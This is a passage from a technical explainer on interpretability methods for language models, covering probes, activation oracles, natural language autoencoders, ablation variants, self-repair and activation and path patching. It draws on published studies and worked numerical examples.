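All these lenses give their readings as tokens. An engineer who already knows what to look for can train a linear probe instead. To find where a model separates the senses of "bank", the engineer would collect sentences containing the word, label each one "river" or "money", and save the stream at "bank" after a chosen layer. Training then fits weights w and a constant b in

p(river) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

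so that the result is close to 1 for river sentences and close to 0 for the others. High accuracy on new sentences shows that a simple linear rule can separate the senses at that layer. Repeating the procedure shows at which layer this first becomes possible.

A probe needs labels in advance, so it won't reveal a confusion that nobody anticipated. It can also succeed for the wrong reason. If most of the river sentences mention fish or water, the probe may detect those subjects even in a model that never connects them with "bank". Sentences such as "The fisherman cashed a cheque at the bank" would help expose this problem. Belrose and colleagues add that a probe trained on correct labels can learn more than the model has. They avoided this by training the tuned lens on the model's own output, whether or not it was correct.

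### Copying a vector into a second prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, get the model to describe its own activations. The method has four steps:

1. Run the original prompt and save the vector at one layer and position.
2. Write a second prompt with a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X".
3. Run the second prompt and, at a chosen layer, replace the placeholder's vector with the saved one.
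4. Let the remaining layers run and read the text that the model generates.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used Patchscopes to follow the last token of "Alexander the Great" through the layers. The generated description changed from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander the Great, as the model brought in information from the earlier words. Patchscopes needs no labelled examples. In twelve tests of factual and commonsense knowledge, it clearly outperformed probes on six and did about as well on five.

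The second prompt doesn't include the original text, so the model can't reread "fishing". But the layers that process the vector afterwards can add knowledge, so some of the description may not come from the vector. At "bank", for example, a vector that contained the word but no particular sense would probably lead to a description of a financial institution, because that is the more common meaning. An engineer could mistake this for a misreading when the model hadn't used the context yet. For comparison, the engineer could patch in the vector for "bank" from a prompt without context.

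### Models trained to describe activations

Researchers have also trained models specifically for this task. Earlier ones had narrow uses, such as answering questions about a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions of any kind about them, such as which kind of bank a vector refers to. The oracles can answer questions quite unlike those they were trained on.

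Activation oracles can also guess the answer from the question. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) quotes a warning from their developers that an oracle often answers "even when confidence is low". One remedy it describes is to sample several answers and keep only those that mostly agree. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking each either-or question with the options in both orders, because an oracle may favour the option it read last. A negative answer doesn't prove that a concept is missing, because a fine-tuned oracle can have blind spots for particular concepts, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026).

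A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words without being asked a question about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two models together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the trained systems recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

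The method helped Anthropic trace a failure in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. Because the descriptions kept referring to Russian, the researchers suspected the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

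Individual statements in the descriptions are often false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked them against the input text and found that broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that statements recurring at several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly level during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports instead that unsupported details increase even as the descriptions become more useful for predicting behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) finds that after long training, the descriptions can do worse on some tests of whether they reveal hidden knowledge or fabrication.

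Good reconstruction doesn't prove that the text describing an activation is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that it only proves the text contains enough information to recreate the activation, which a false text could do by serving as a kind of code. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that supports this objection. The researchers started one autoencoder on deliberately bad guesses, such as describing a baking recipe as a text about dogs. After training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as one that started from sensible guesses, but 99.3% of its statements were still implausible.

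### Information the model doesn't use

Even an accurate readout shows only that information is present in the stream, not that the model uses it. If a probe finds the river sense at layer 12 but the model's output still describes the bank as a financial institution, the later layers may not have used that information or may have given more weight to something else. Similarly, *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that language-model agents that give in to a majority still represent the premise they started with. Vision-language models can also encode a correct answer without outputting it.

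Conversely, a model can use a concept that doesn't appear in the Jacobian readout. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The model supplied one, but "adjective" never appeared in the readout. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model had therefore used the grammatical category in both cases, but the readout showed it only when the model had to name it.

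To find out whether a model uses what a readout shows, an engineer has to change the vector and let the run continue. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and found "Soccer" in the readout. They replaced that part of the stream with the equivalent for "Rugby", and the model then named rugby as the sport it had thought of.

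## Removing a component and measuring the change

The simplest way to find out whether a model uses a component is to take the component out, which researchers call ablation. The engineer runs a prompt normally, runs it again without the component, and subtracts:

ablation effect = output metric with the component removed − output metric with it intact

If the metric is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, a negative effect means that the component supported the right answer. On the fishing prompt, the difference is −1. Suppose removing one head raises it to +0.5. The effect is +1.5, so the head was pushing the model towards the wrong answer. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because it would probably not move the difference past zero.

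Ablation reveals only the contributions a component makes. If the model misreads "bank" because no head carried information from "fishing" to it, ablating any head may have an effect near zero. The engineer can then ablate heads on a similar prompt that the model answers correctly, to find which ones normally carry this information.

### What to put in the component's place

Later layers need some vector from the component, so removing it really means replacing its activation. There are four common replacements.

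| Ablation | Replacement | What the effect measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | The whole contribution, including any part that is the same on every input | Zero may be far from anything the component normally outputs |
| Mean | The component's average activation over many prompts | What this input's activation adds to the usual one | The average may be a value the component never outputs |
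| Resample | The component's activation on another prompt, chosen at random | The cost of responding to a different input | The value is realistic but may contradict the rest of the run |
| Optimal | The constant that changes the model's predictions least over a set of prompts | The smallest loss possible without information about the input | The constant takes training to find and depends on the set of prompts |

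Suppose the logit difference equals a head's output minus 4, and the head outputs 4.8 on this prompt and 5.0 on average. With the head intact, the logit difference is 0.8. Zero ablation lowers it by 4.8, to −4, and flips the answer. Mean ablation raises it by 0.2, to 1.0. The head therefore looks indispensable under zero ablation but slightly harmful under mean ablation.

Both results are correct. The head adds a roughly constant 5 and the rest of the network adds −4, so the answer depends on that constant. But the head's response to this particular prompt hardly matters. Mean ablation is usually more useful for finding the cause of a misreading, because a constant contributes just as much on the prompts the model gets right.

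The result of resample ablation depends on which prompt is drawn. If the head outputs 3 on half of the other prompts and 7 on the rest, the effect is −1.8 or +2.2, so the engineer has to average over many draws. Mean ablation would insert 5, a value the head never outputs on those prompts. This is harmless in the simple sum above, but later layers of a real network may respond unpredictably to an unfamiliar value.

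Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish between deletion, where the model loses information the component was carrying, and spoofing, where it receives false information instead. Suppose an engineer runs a prompt about fishing and replaces a head's output at "bank" with its output from a prompt about mortgages. The model loses the fishing context and also receives a mortgage context. It may then answer as if the prompt had been about mortgages, or the conflicting information may put later layers into a state that never occurred in training.

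Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, keeps spoofing to a minimum. It replaces the activation with

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x with activation a), M(x))

where x ranges over a set of prompts, M(x) is the model's normal prediction and L measures how far the altered prediction is from it. No replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and a mixture cannot do better than the best constant in it. No formula gives a*, so researchers search for it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts this search at the mean and stops after at most 1,000 steps.

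Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small using indirect object identification, a standard test. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and the right answer is "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. They conclude that most of the damage in the older measurements came from spoofing.

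Setting an activation to zero can reverse a signal instead of removing it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares pairs of true and false statements that are otherwise the same. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to 2 removes the distinction. Setting it to 0 goes past the value for the false statement, so later layers receive a stronger sign of falsehood than the false statement would produce. On a scale where the normal value counts as +1, the midpoint as 0 and the false statement's value as −1, zero ablation gives this neuron a dose of −2. The dose varies from pair to pair, and an engineer who sets the activation to zero cannot control it.

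### Self-repair

Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because later components change their output once an earlier one is gone. To measure this, researchers calculate the component's direct effect, which is how much its own addition to the residual stream shifts the answer's logit with everything else held fixed. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, changes in later components must have made up the other 0.3, an effect called self-repair.

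In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention and MLP blocks one at a time in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced a block's activations with its activations from 15 other prompts and measured how the direct effects of all later blocks changed.

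Removing an attention block sometimes made a later one contribute more. Late MLP blocks that had been lowering the top answer's logit also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where these changes were strongest, they made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, but DeepMind had trained this model without it.

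Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads instead of whole attention blocks, and ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens of the model's training data and ran similar tests on other models. Ablating many of the heads in later layers triggered self-repair, but the repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

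Some of this repair came from normalisation rather than from other components. The final normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains. If the right answer has a logit of 10 and the enlargement is 2%, the logit gains about 0.2. Removing a head that had contributed 0.15 would then raise the logit overall, so the head would seem harmful.

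Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens on which each attention head had its largest direct effect and found that normalisation offset around 30% of that effect on average, though they call this a rough figure. In the head they examined most closely, zero ablation changed the size of the residual stream more than the other ablation methods did. They recommend either holding the normalisation factor at its original value or avoiding zero ablation.

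Later measurements suggest that self-repair may weaken as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models on the test with Mary and John. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and estimated how the score changes when this removes 0.5 logits of direct contribution. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, later changes brought the score slightly above its original value. In the largest, with 12 billion, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost.

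Much of the difference comes from copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. In the smallest model, they normally lower it by about 1.1 logits, but by less when the retrieval heads are removed. In the largest model, they lower it by only 0.2 logits, so weaker suppression can raise the score only slightly.

The 12-billion-parameter model still has backup heads. In another test, Gupta and colleagues removed a direct contribution of 0.85 logits from it, and the score fell by 0.58. When they also prevented the backup heads from responding, it fell by 0.88, so the backup heads had offset about 0.3 logits of the loss. Yet the net response of all the remaining attention heads was only 0.07 logits, possibly because other heads changed in the opposite direction. The researchers found a similar trend with size in OPT, another family of models, but they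 tested only one task, and both families are several years old.

The term "self-repair" may give the wrong idea of what happens. Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing in the model reacts to damage. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers weakened and then reversed the signal from these neurons in steps, and measured what 81 neurons and other directions downstream contributed at each step. A straight line described the results fairly well:

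contribution = constant + slope × dose

Of the 81, 68 had a reliable slope, whereas a backup that switched on only after damage would stay flat and then jump. The slope was negative in 52. These act as counterweights, which always partly oppose the main neurons, so weakening the main signal also weakens the opposition. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at doses in between reasonably well. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response the researchers checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ordinary text.

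This is a better explanation than a mechanism that detects damage, at least for true-or-false verdicts. But removing a component still lowers the score by less than the component was contributing, so the engineer's problem remains. The models in these later studies have at most 12 billion parameters, so the amount of repair in the largest current models could be quite different.

### Removing components together

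A small ablation effect does not show that a component is unused. Imagine that head A adds 3 to the logit difference and that head B adds whatever is needed to bring the total to 3, which is normally nothing. Head C never adds anything. Removing A has no effect, because B takes over. Removing B or C alone has no effect either. All three heads look irrelevant, yet removing A and B together costs 3. (Restoring either A or B in a run that lacks both would reveal its role, which is one reason to swap activations as well as remove them.)

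*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that measuring components one at a time in an intact model cannot always distinguish B from C, because the two can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect until A is removed. An engineer could test every combination, but the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

Gong and colleagues avoid most of this work by starting from a set of components that the engineer already considers important. They measure the ablation effect of every other component twice, once with that set in place and once without it:

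score = size of effect with the set removed − size of effect with the set intact

C scores zero and B scores high. A component that matters equally with and without the set also scores zero, so the highest-ranked components are those that become more important when the set is removed.

Three attention heads in GPT-2 small help copy the right name to the output. In one test, removing all three lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads, which earlier research had identified, raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

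The score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Some of this could have been a general response to damage, so the researchers also removed other groups of three heads whose loss did about as much harm. With those groups removed, the ranking did not identify the backups. In another test, the researchers removed the three original heads and held the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs so that those eight could not compensate. The logit difference fell by another 0.90.

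The results are weaker outside this well-studied example. In twelve further cases, Gong and colleagues directly measured how much repair each head did. The score agreed in direction with these measurements in eleven cases, but the average rank correlation was only about 0.12. The method also needs a plausible first set to start from, which an engineer facing an unexplained misreading may not have.

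### Removing a single direction

An engineer can also ablate something smaller than a head, such as the direction that a linear probe uses to separate the river and money senses of "bank". If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the edited stream is

h′ = h − (h · w)w

Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe* that the information targeted by a removal is usually still there afterward. A collapse in accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the model needs that information, and unchanged accuracy doesn't establish that the model doesn't use it.

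Suppose the stream stores the same fact y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but the ablation hasn't removed the fact, because a new probe trained on the edited vectors can read y from the second number. The model's accuracy falls if later layers use the first number and stays the same if they use the second.

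Jiang trained small transformers and other sequence models on three tasks: tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, composing permutations of three objects, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. In each run, Jiang removed the direction the probe used and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, removing the direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third, even though a new probe could still read the depth as well as before.

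A stronger test removes many directions. The engineer fits a probe, deletes its direction, fits another to the remainder, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance. The engineer then deletes all these directions from the running model to test whether it still works without the information in a form a linear probe can read. Deleting an equal number of random directions serves as a control.

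On the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, this procedure showed that the models needed information that had seemed unused when only one direction was removed. Removing one direction had reduced accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%, but removing the whole set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, while removing random sets of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%.

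One run had the opposite result. After 23 directions were removed from a small Mamba model (a type that processes text without attention) on the odd-or-even task, a new probe scored 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model's own accuracy did not fall, so the model evidently did not need the information in linear form at that layer.

The stronger test also has limits. On the bracket task, it removed 100 of the 128 directions, the most allowed, and removing that many at random also does serious damage. In pretrained models of 130 and 160 million parameters, the probes reached chance in only 4 of 16 runs before the procedure hit its limit. The procedure also removes only what a linear probe can detect, so information in a more complicated form may survive. Still, refitting the probe once takes little compute, and an engineer who deletes the "river" direction should do it before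 drawing any conclusion from the model's answer.

Jiang also found that the layer where a probe works best can differ from the layer where ablation does the most damage. In a fine-tuned Pythia-160M, the probe for bracket depth was most accurate at layer 11, at 98.8%, but removing its direction did the most harm at layer 7, with a drop of about 30 percentage points. The size of that drop varied widely between training runs. Neither result shows which layer an engineer should edit to correct a failure.

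### One connection or many

The number of components that produce an effect can differ greatly between tasks that look almost the same. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Each state has one of four visible positions and a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. Two versions of the task, Q8 and D8, named after the mathematical groups they use, have the same moves and visible positions but different rules for updating the bit.

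The researchers changed the hidden bit in the residual stream at layer 12 without changing the written text. The model then calculated the next bit from the altered value in 80% of cases in Q8 and 91% in D8. To find out how the altered value reached the next prediction, they ablated 38 candidates one at a time. Some were attention connections between two token positions at a single layer, and others were parts of the weights added in fine-tuning. The metric was the share of predictions that followed the altered bit minus the share that followed the original.

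In Q8, a single connection at layer 22 accounted for nearly the whole effect. It runs from the token for the current hidden bit to the position where the model predicts the next one. Removing it lowered the metric from 0.595 to 0.035, a 94% reduction, and putting it back restored the original value. The next most important candidate accounted for only 15%. Removing a similar connection that starts at the token for the visible position made almost no difference.

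The same connection was the strongest in D8, but removing it reduced the effect by only 24%. Shih and colleagues then chose four connections, at layers 19, 22, 23 and 25, and removed them together. This reduced the effect by an average of 68.7% over ten sets of test prompts, eight of which they had not used to choose the connections. On those eight, the metric fell by 0.532, compared with a median of 0.055 for 1,000 random groups of four.

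Removing the four connections together did more damage than the sum of removing each one alone, much like removing the name-copying heads and their backups in GPT-2. Removing them only one at a time would therefore have understated their importance. Nearly a third of the effect remained after all four were removed, so part of the route in D8 is still unknown.

The 94% figure measures the effect of the researchers' edit, not the model's ability to do the task. Without the layer-22 connection, the model still predicted the right bit in about 80% of unedited runs in Q8, which suggests that it had another way to compute the bit. Shih and colleagues repeated the edit successfully in Mistral-7B but did not search for the connections there, so the contrast between the two tasks has been shown in only one base model.

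## Swapping activations between two runs

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its value on a randomly chosen prompt. In activation patching, the engineer instead chooses a second prompt that differs from the first in one known way. If the swap changes the answer, the engineer has some idea of what information the activation carried.

Suppose a model misreads "bank" in "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank." but reads it correctly when "net" replaces "rod". The run on the "net" prompt, where the model behaves as wanted, is the clean run, and the run on the "rod" prompt is the corrupted run.

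1. Check that both prompts have the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up.
2. Run the clean prompt and store its activations. The logit difference, "no" minus "yes", is +3.
3. Run the corrupted prompt. The difference is −1, so the model wrongly answers "yes".
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the residual stream at "bank" after layer 12, with the stored one. The later layers compute from it, and the difference is now +2.
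5. Repeat step 4 for other layers, positions or components.

Researchers who study how a model performs a task usually start from a prompt it answers correctly and corrupt that prompt. In debugging, the failed run can serve as the corrupted one. For example, *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), a study of how models combine several tokens into one word, patches activations from inputs where the model succeeds into inputs where it fails. Other variants copy an activation from a later layer into an earlier one (back-patching) or from one model into another.

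The usual score is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 0.75

LD is the logit difference. A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean result. The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. In this example, the answer flips at 0.25, where the logit difference reaches 0. The score is unreliable when the two runs have similar logit differences. If the clean difference is +0.1 and the corrupted one is −0.1, a shift of only 0.1 counts as a recovery of 0.5.

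Some patches always give a recovery of 1. Copying the stream from "net" to "rod" before the first layer does so because it turns one prompt into the other, and copying the stream at the final position after the last layer does so because the model computes its answer from that vector alone. Patches between these two points are more informative. If recovery at "bank" is near 0 after layer 8 and 0.75 after layer 12, most of the relevant information arrived there between those layers. The engineer can then patch the heads and MLP blocks in those layers one at a time to find which ones brought it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this order, from coarse patches to fine ones. Each patch takes one forward pass, though fast approximations exist for large models.

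### Restoring or corrupting

The steps above restore a clean activation in a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising does the reverse, inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run. Denoising tests whether an activation is enough to restore the right behaviour, while noising tests whether the behaviour depends on it, so a component can pass one test and fail the other.

Suppose components A and B each output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and a third component combines them.

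| Combination | Clean run | Corrupted run | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: max(A, B) | 1 | 0 | max(1, 0) = 1 | max(0, 1) = 1 |
| AND: min(A, B) | 1 | 0 | min(1, 0) = 0 | min(0, 1) = 0 |
| Average: (A + B)/2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If either A or B is enough to produce the correct output (OR), restoring A repairs the output completely, but corrupting A does no harm because B is still intact. An engineer who only corrupts activations would conclude that A is irrelevant. If the output requires both (AND), corrupting A destroys it, but restoring A alone doesn't fix it because B is still wrong, so an engineer who only restores activations would miss A.

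Some published explanations get this wrong. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts patching for non-experts, describes restoring an activation and concludes that if the output stays the same, "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere". With AND, the activation the engineer just patched may hold half of that information. A diagram caption in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) associates OR with inserting corrupted activations into a clean run, but patching in that direction misses OR.

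Unlike in the table, A may also be the only component that is wrong in the failed run. If B already outputs 1, restoring A gives min(1, 1) = 1, so denoising identifies A. This is a good reason to choose prompts that differ as little as possible.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that most automated searches for circuits (sets of components that together produce a behaviour) only insert corrupted activations, and so find at best some of the components joined by OR. They propose running one search that corrupts activations and another that restores clean ones, then comparing the results. Connections found only by corrupting belong to an AND, those found only by restoring belong to an OR, and those found by both have additive effects. Both searches must be equally strict, or some additive connections end up in the wrong group.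 In their experiments, OR usually joined backup routes for the same function, while AND often joined different functions that the task needed.

### Noise or a matched prompt

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find where a model recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Eiffel Tower", and then restored clean activations in a few adjacent layers at a time. Restoring MLP activations in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject, had the largest effect. The alternative to adding noise is to replace the subject with a similar one of the same length, such as "The Colosseum".

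*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared noise with matched prompts on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. The effect of restoring MLP blocks peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hard to see with matched prompts. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers were restored at once. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, matched prompts gave the sharper peak, so noise does not always exaggerate the effect.

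A second experiment, on GPT-2 small, suggests why the methods disagree. It used the test with Mary and John, where the right answer is the name that isn't repeated. Three heads, called Name Movers, copy this name to the output, and the S-Inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name. On clean prompts, the Name Movers give the right name 58% of their attention. After a matched replacement, they behave the same way with the two names exchanged. After noise, they divide their attention almost evenly between the two names, at 26% and 21%.

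Zhang and Nanda then restored the output of the S-Inhibition heads. Recovery was 1.04 with matched prompts but 0.49 with noise, so the noise had apparently damaged something besides the information about which name was repeated. They call this evidence tentative but recommend matched prompts wherever possible.

They also found that the choice of metric affects the result. One head in GPT-2 small lowers the right name's score, so restoring its clean output should make the answer worse. But the corrupted prompt had already reduced the right name's probability to 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than three percentage points. Patching the head lowered it by 2.2 points, less than the 2.7 needed to count as a detection. The logit difference has no lower limit, and it detected the head. On the factual prompts, the last token of the subject also looked more important when measured by probability.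 Its total effect was 4.33 times that of the middle tokens, compared with 1.22 times when measured by the logit difference.

Restoring several layers together, as Meng and colleagues did, also produced a higher peak than summing the effects of restoring each layer separately. In GPT-2 XL, with noise corruption and probability as the metric, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times that sum for patches of three, five and ten adjacent MLP layers, respectively. The result therefore applies to the group of layers and shouldn't be attributed to the middle one.

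Zhang and Nanda tested models with up to 6 billion parameters and only restored clean activations. Heimersheim and Nanda's 2024 guide covers both restoring clean activations and inserting corrupted ones, and it separates exploring from confirming. An engineer explores by patching components one at a time, using prompts that differ slightly. To confirm a suspected circuit, the engineer corrupts everything outside it on a wide range of prompts and checks that the behaviour remains.

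Much of the work from 2026 keeps this approach but sets stricter criteria for a successful patch. *Test, then Route* (2026) counts a flipped answer only if the two candidate answers together keep at least 30% of the probability, which excludes patches that merely break the model. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) requires the original patch to outperform two controls. One takes the activations from a prompt that follows the same rule with different random tokens, and the other patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads outside the suspected circuit.

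### Whether single results add up

If patching head B raises the logit difference by 0.5, an engineer may assume it would do the same after a repair to head A. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time generally can't test this assumption. Their test needs four results:

contrast = Y(A and B replaced) − Y(A replaced) − Y(B replaced) + Y(neither replaced)

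Y is the output metric, usually the logit difference. Starting from the clean run in the table above, the contrast is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1 for OR and 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +1 for AND. For the average, it is 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 0, so B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed. To measure Y with only A replaced, the engineer must hold B at its clean output. Ordinary patching doesn't give this value because it lets B respond to the change in A.

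Single patches leave more undetermined as the number of components grows. Suppose each component's output is one number and the logit difference is a cubic function of these numbers. With five components, the function has 56 coefficients. If each component responds linearly to the others, patching them one at a time fixes only 16 combinations of coefficients, leaving 71.4% of the degrees of freedom undetermined. With two components, 30% remain undetermined.

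The situation is less extreme in trained models. Kadu and colleagues recorded pairs of attention blocks in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Single patches could in principle distinguish all the cubic functions, because the models' responses scattered around any simple curve. But in 171 of 185 runs, the mean square of the expected interaction was more than ten times as large when the researchers patched both blocks together.

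They then measured the contrast directly for the S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers of GPT-2 small. In the median run, changing an S-Inhibition head altered a Name Mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, though the largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also found small contrasts. A planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of those contrasts were too close to the numerical noise. The test also held the Name Mover's output fixed, so it excluded the S-Inhibition heads' normal effect, which is to change that output. The results still suggest that the outputs of these two kinds of head combine almost additively once they are in the residual stream.

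### Following one path

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, whereas path patching changes the input of only one receiving component. The residual stream is a sum that includes each earlier component's output, so the engineer can replace only the sending component's term in the receiver's input and recompute the receiver, while the other components still read the original stream.

This distinguishes two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. Component A may affect the answer only through B, or it may affect the answer through a direct path while B uses A's output to strengthen or weaken the effect.

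Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the method with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Corrupting either embedding, the head or the neuron breaks the circuit, so noising reveals all four. Restoring one activation at a time reveals only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects the clean embeddings and head and so restores the answer even while those parts are still corrupted.

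With path patching, the engineer can get the circuit working again by restoring just two paths, one from "Nobel" to the head and one from "Peace" to the neuron. This shows where each word enters the circuit. Blaming only the neuron would have missed that the failure began when the head didn't copy "Nobel".

### Testing a proposed algorithm

Some researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, usually when testing a hypothesis about the algorithm a model follows. For the sentences about Mary and John, the hypothesis might be that the model first works out whether the repeated name came first or second, then outputs the name in the other position. The researcher picks an activation that supposedly stores this position and replaces it with its value from a sentence where the two names are in the opposite order. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now give the wrong name.

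Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, explain that a score of 100% means the algorithm faithfully describes the model under the swaps tested. Real models rarely reach that score.

The position of a name is a single yes-or-no fact, so it may occupy only one direction in the activation. A method called distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction v, of length 1, until swapping along it produces the predicted answers as often as possible. The swap is

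h patched = h + (v · h source − v · h) v

where h is the original activation and h source is the one from the other run. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was.

### Dormant pathways

A swap along a trained direction can produce the right answer for the wrong reason. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

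h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0.

Suppose the input is 1 and the engineer patches from a run on 5. Swapping the third unit gives h = (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve the third unit, gives h = (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 again. This swap adds half of the difference between the runs' first units to the second unit, activating a pathway that was dormant in both runs. An engineer who saw only the output might conclude that the network stores its input in the first two units.

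MLP blocks have many directions that allow this. In GPT-2 small, the second matrix of each block converts 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position of the repeated name in the neurons of layer 8 and, separately, in the residual stream after that layer. They measured how much each swap reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. The aim was a reduction above 100%, which means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

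| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Swaps that flipped the answer |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part the next matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that later weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

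Swapping the entire MLP activation did not push the model towards the wrong name, but swapping one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the part of the direction that doesn't change the next matrix's output was removed. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect when the corresponding part was removed, and Makelov and colleagues consider it a faithful representation of the position.

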